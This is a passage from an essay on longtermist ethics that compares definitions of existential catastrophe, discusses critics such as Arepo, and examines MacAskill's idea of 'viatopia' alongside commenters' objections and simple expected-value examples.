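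Cremer and Kemp regard expected-value definitions as a more abstract version of the same approach. They are right that abstraction can hide assumptions, since a reader who sees a one-in-six estimate of existential risk can't tell which values went into it. But separating the ethics from the research wouldn't remove all value judgements. Somebody must still decide which dangers deserve study, and nobody would estimate how long a tyranny might last unless they thought it mattered. Cremer and Kemp want many more people to take part in such decisions, through surveys and public deliberation. Their proposal concerns who makes the value judgements, so researchers could adopt it under any of the definitions.

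### Should we drop the threshold?

Some longtermists object to the category itself. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that an "existential catastrophe" need not threaten anyone's existence or look like a catastrophe to anyone alive. For example, if everyone came to believe that adding happy people to the world has no value, they might never settle space, and their change of opinion would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours the view that additional happy lives make the world better, but doesn't think the terminology should presuppose it.

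Arepo would consider the quantity of future life separately from its quality, and would stop dividing disasters into "recoverable" and "unrecoverable" ones. Arepo argues that most unrecoverable disasters do their damage by keeping people on Earth, where they die out much sooner than if they had spread through space, so nearly all of the loss comes from early extinction. But many smaller setbacks also make early extinction slightly more likely, and Arepo thinks this may be true even of the 2008 financial crisis. Because the two kinds of disaster differ in degree, Arepo recommends estimating the expected loss directly.

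Suppose a political setback has a 60% chance of happening and would remove 1% of the future's expected value, while a permanent takeover has a 0.5% chance and would remove 95%. The expected loss is 0.6% of that value for the setback and 0.475% for the takeover. Only the takeover is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test, so someone who looks only at events above the threshold would overlook the setback, even though its expected loss is slightly larger.

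This is the right way to compare projects when we have the numbers, and it fits the earlier finding that a project to prevent coups is worth the same under every definition. But we rarely have them. Nobody can say with confidence how a financial crisis affects the chance of settling other galaxies, whereas people can often agree that a disaster would destroy most of what matters without measuring how much. Arepo planned to build a model and fill it with best guesses.

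The claim that unrecoverable disasters are really early extinctions also holds only if regimes eventually end. Arepo quotes Ord's remark that dystopias must end eventually, and accepts that the claim fails for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death. MacAskill and Assadi's argument that AI could enforce institutions indefinitely makes this exception harder to dismiss. A tyranny that spread to other stars would do its damage by making lives worse, without causing early extinction.

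"Humanity" is also ambiguous. In the comments on Arepo's post, a reader called Fai thought that "humanity" and "future people" lead readers to forget animals and other sentient beings. Another reader replied by quoting *The Precipice*, where Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, not because only humans count. So "humanity's potential" means what humans could bring about, for themselves and for others. Ord uses the phrase largely to identify who can shape the future, but many readers will think it describes who lives in it.

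### The case for keeping the broad term

Bostrom used one broad term because the risks it covers have similar stakes. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks are those that affect all or almost all future generations and have "crushing" severity, meaning they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. When he wrote in 2013, most discussion of existential risk concerned only extinction, and he wanted to draw attention to the other kinds.

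The broad term is still useful for this, because a list of extinction risks would leave out the dictatorship and any AI takeover with human survivors. Irreversible disasters also share a practical problem, since we can't wait for the first one and learn from it. Whether the danger is a pandemic or a coup, we have to act in advance, often without any close precedent.

The pleasant but poor future fits this rationale badly. People in it may live far better than we do, so "crushing" seems the wrong word, and it belongs in the group only because of what they failed to achieve. Leaving such futures out would limit the term to outcomes that most people would recognise as disasters. If we include them, we should say so, because many listeners will assume they are excluded.

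Greaves says the broader concept would ideally have a different name, but she keeps "existential" for continuity. A speaker can avoid most of the confusion by answering the four questions. For example, "a permanent world dictatorship in which billions of people live in misery" is longer than "an existential catastrophe" but much more specific.

### Aims that cover both surviving and flourishing

Some longtermists have proposed aims that don't require choosing between survival and flourishing. Bostrom proposes that we keep our options open. On his view, preventing existential catastrophe preserves our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, so survival work includes protecting the conditions for a good future.

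In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the same concerns in sequence. Humanity should first reach *existential security*, where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake a *long reflection* on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to realise its potential. If humanity rushed to build utopia, it might build the wrong one, and once it is safe it has time to decide carefully.

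MacAskill also promoted the long reflection, but now prefers a more general aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines *viatopia* as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill thinks a society can recognise a good position without knowing its destination, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. His provisional list of a viatopia's features includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. Such a society would also keep many futures open and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, though MacAskill thinks the reflecting might not take long if superintelligent AI did much of the thinking.

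MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, with no larger goal. He thinks the second approach won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, because we would need some way to choose between priorities, such as speeding up AI to cure diseases or slowing it down to become wiser.

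MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a more exact definition in a footnote. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. In the notation of his earlier model,

S × F ≥ 0.5

This definition doesn't require low existential risk, although MacAskill expects a viatopia to have very little. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction qualifies, because its expected value is 60% of that best future's value. He offers another version for people who doubt that we can measure value so precisely, in which a viatopia is very likely to lead to a near-best outcome and very unlikely to lead to an astronomically bad one. The same society would fail that test because a 60% chance isn't "very likely".

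Low risk alone isn't enough either. If S is 99%, F must still be at least about 50.5%. A common-sense utopia permanently stuck at 5% of the best feasible value would be completely safe but fall far short. If its people could still change course, and had an even chance of reaching the best feasible future, it would be a viatopia. Daily life might be the same in both societies, but they differ in whether they can change course and where they are heading.

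### Can we recognise a viatopia?

Several people questioned the idea in comments under MacAskill's essay in January 2026. David Mathers asked why we should be better at describing viatopia than we have been at describing utopia. MacAskill's comparison with a good education partly answers this, since we can see that avoiding nuclear war helps with almost any goal. The comparison is less convincing for the items on his list about good reasoning.

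Wei Dai pressed that weakness by pointing out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a society lets the better ones win. He doubted that most people can reflect well on their values, and he expected AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. He thought a solution might require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. If so, nobody could yet tell whether a society had reached viatopia, though we could still rule out some societies, such as one where a dictator punishes dissent.

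Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth, which is surprising given how much MacAskill has written about the danger. Keeping many futures open seems to require avoiding such concentration, but stating that condition explicitly would be clearer.

Another commenter, Simon, asked for examples where someone aiming for viatopia would act differently from someone who just solved urgent problems. He suggested that markets might be enough if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that even a perfectly working market can leave one person with a great outcome and billions in misery, and Simon agreed that redistribution would be needed too. Their exchange shows that two people could both accept viatopia as their goal and still want very different economies.

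Tristan Katz objected to offering a positive vision. He argued that if the transition to superintelligence is so dangerous, the priority is to delay it, and that an attractive picture of what comes afterwards might mislead people. Jonas Hallgren answered that delay may not be possible, and that people find it easier to work towards something specific than to avoid something. Delay and viatopia are compatible, though, because MacAskill's list of questions includes whether to slow AI down.

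### What the contrast adds

We need a separate idea of flourishing even if preventing existential catastrophe already includes keeping our options alive, because a society can avoid every existential catastrophe and still lose most of what it could have had. Suppose we count any future worth less than 10% of the best feasible one as an existential catastrophe. A society certain to achieve 40% then faces no existential risk, although it will lose 60% of the possible value. Someone whose only goal was to reduce existential risk would see no reason to improve that society, even though it isn't a viatopia.

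*Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as the next step in a longer history. Late twentieth-century fears of nuclear winter led people to think about extinction in general, and Bostrom then widened the concern to other existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi want to widen it again, to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". Their wording avoids the boundary between surviving and flourishing, and it includes permanent losses too small to count as catastrophes.

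Ord would leave most questions about the ideal future until humanity is safe, which makes sense if those questions can wait. MacAskill and Assadi think some of them may not be able to wait, because governments might soon have to decide what rights digital minds have, how countries may claim resources in space and what powers a global institution should hold. Some of these decisions could become permanent.

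The best order depends on which decisions will still be open later. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. If we spend all our money on safety, S rises to 0.9. If we spend some of it persuading governments to put an expiry date in a treaty on space resources, S rises only to 0.85, but F rises to 0.15. Dividing the money is better if the treaty would otherwise be permanent, because the expected value is then 0.1275 instead of 0.09. But if later generations could have renegotiated the treaty, and F would have reached 0.15 without our help, spending everything on safety is better, because the expected value is then 0.135.

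Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would keep such decisions open. They suggest clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties, and a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. MacAskill would class these proposals as work on Flourishing, but they would also protect Ord's long reflection, which would achieve little if governments had already made the important choices irreversibly.

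The way we reach safety can also damage what comes after. For example, a strong world government that ended the threat of bioweapons might also suppress the debate that a long reflection needs. If we put off all thinking about flourishing until humanity is safe, we might not notice this danger until the government is too powerful to change.

A commenter under *Against Maxipok* thought that if we avoid existential catastrophe, most of the remaining value depends on whether humanity has a thorough process for deciding what to do with its future, and on what share of its resources it uses in line with the results. On this view, people can leave many questions about the best future to that process, but they have to set it up, and win support for following it, before others divide the resources.
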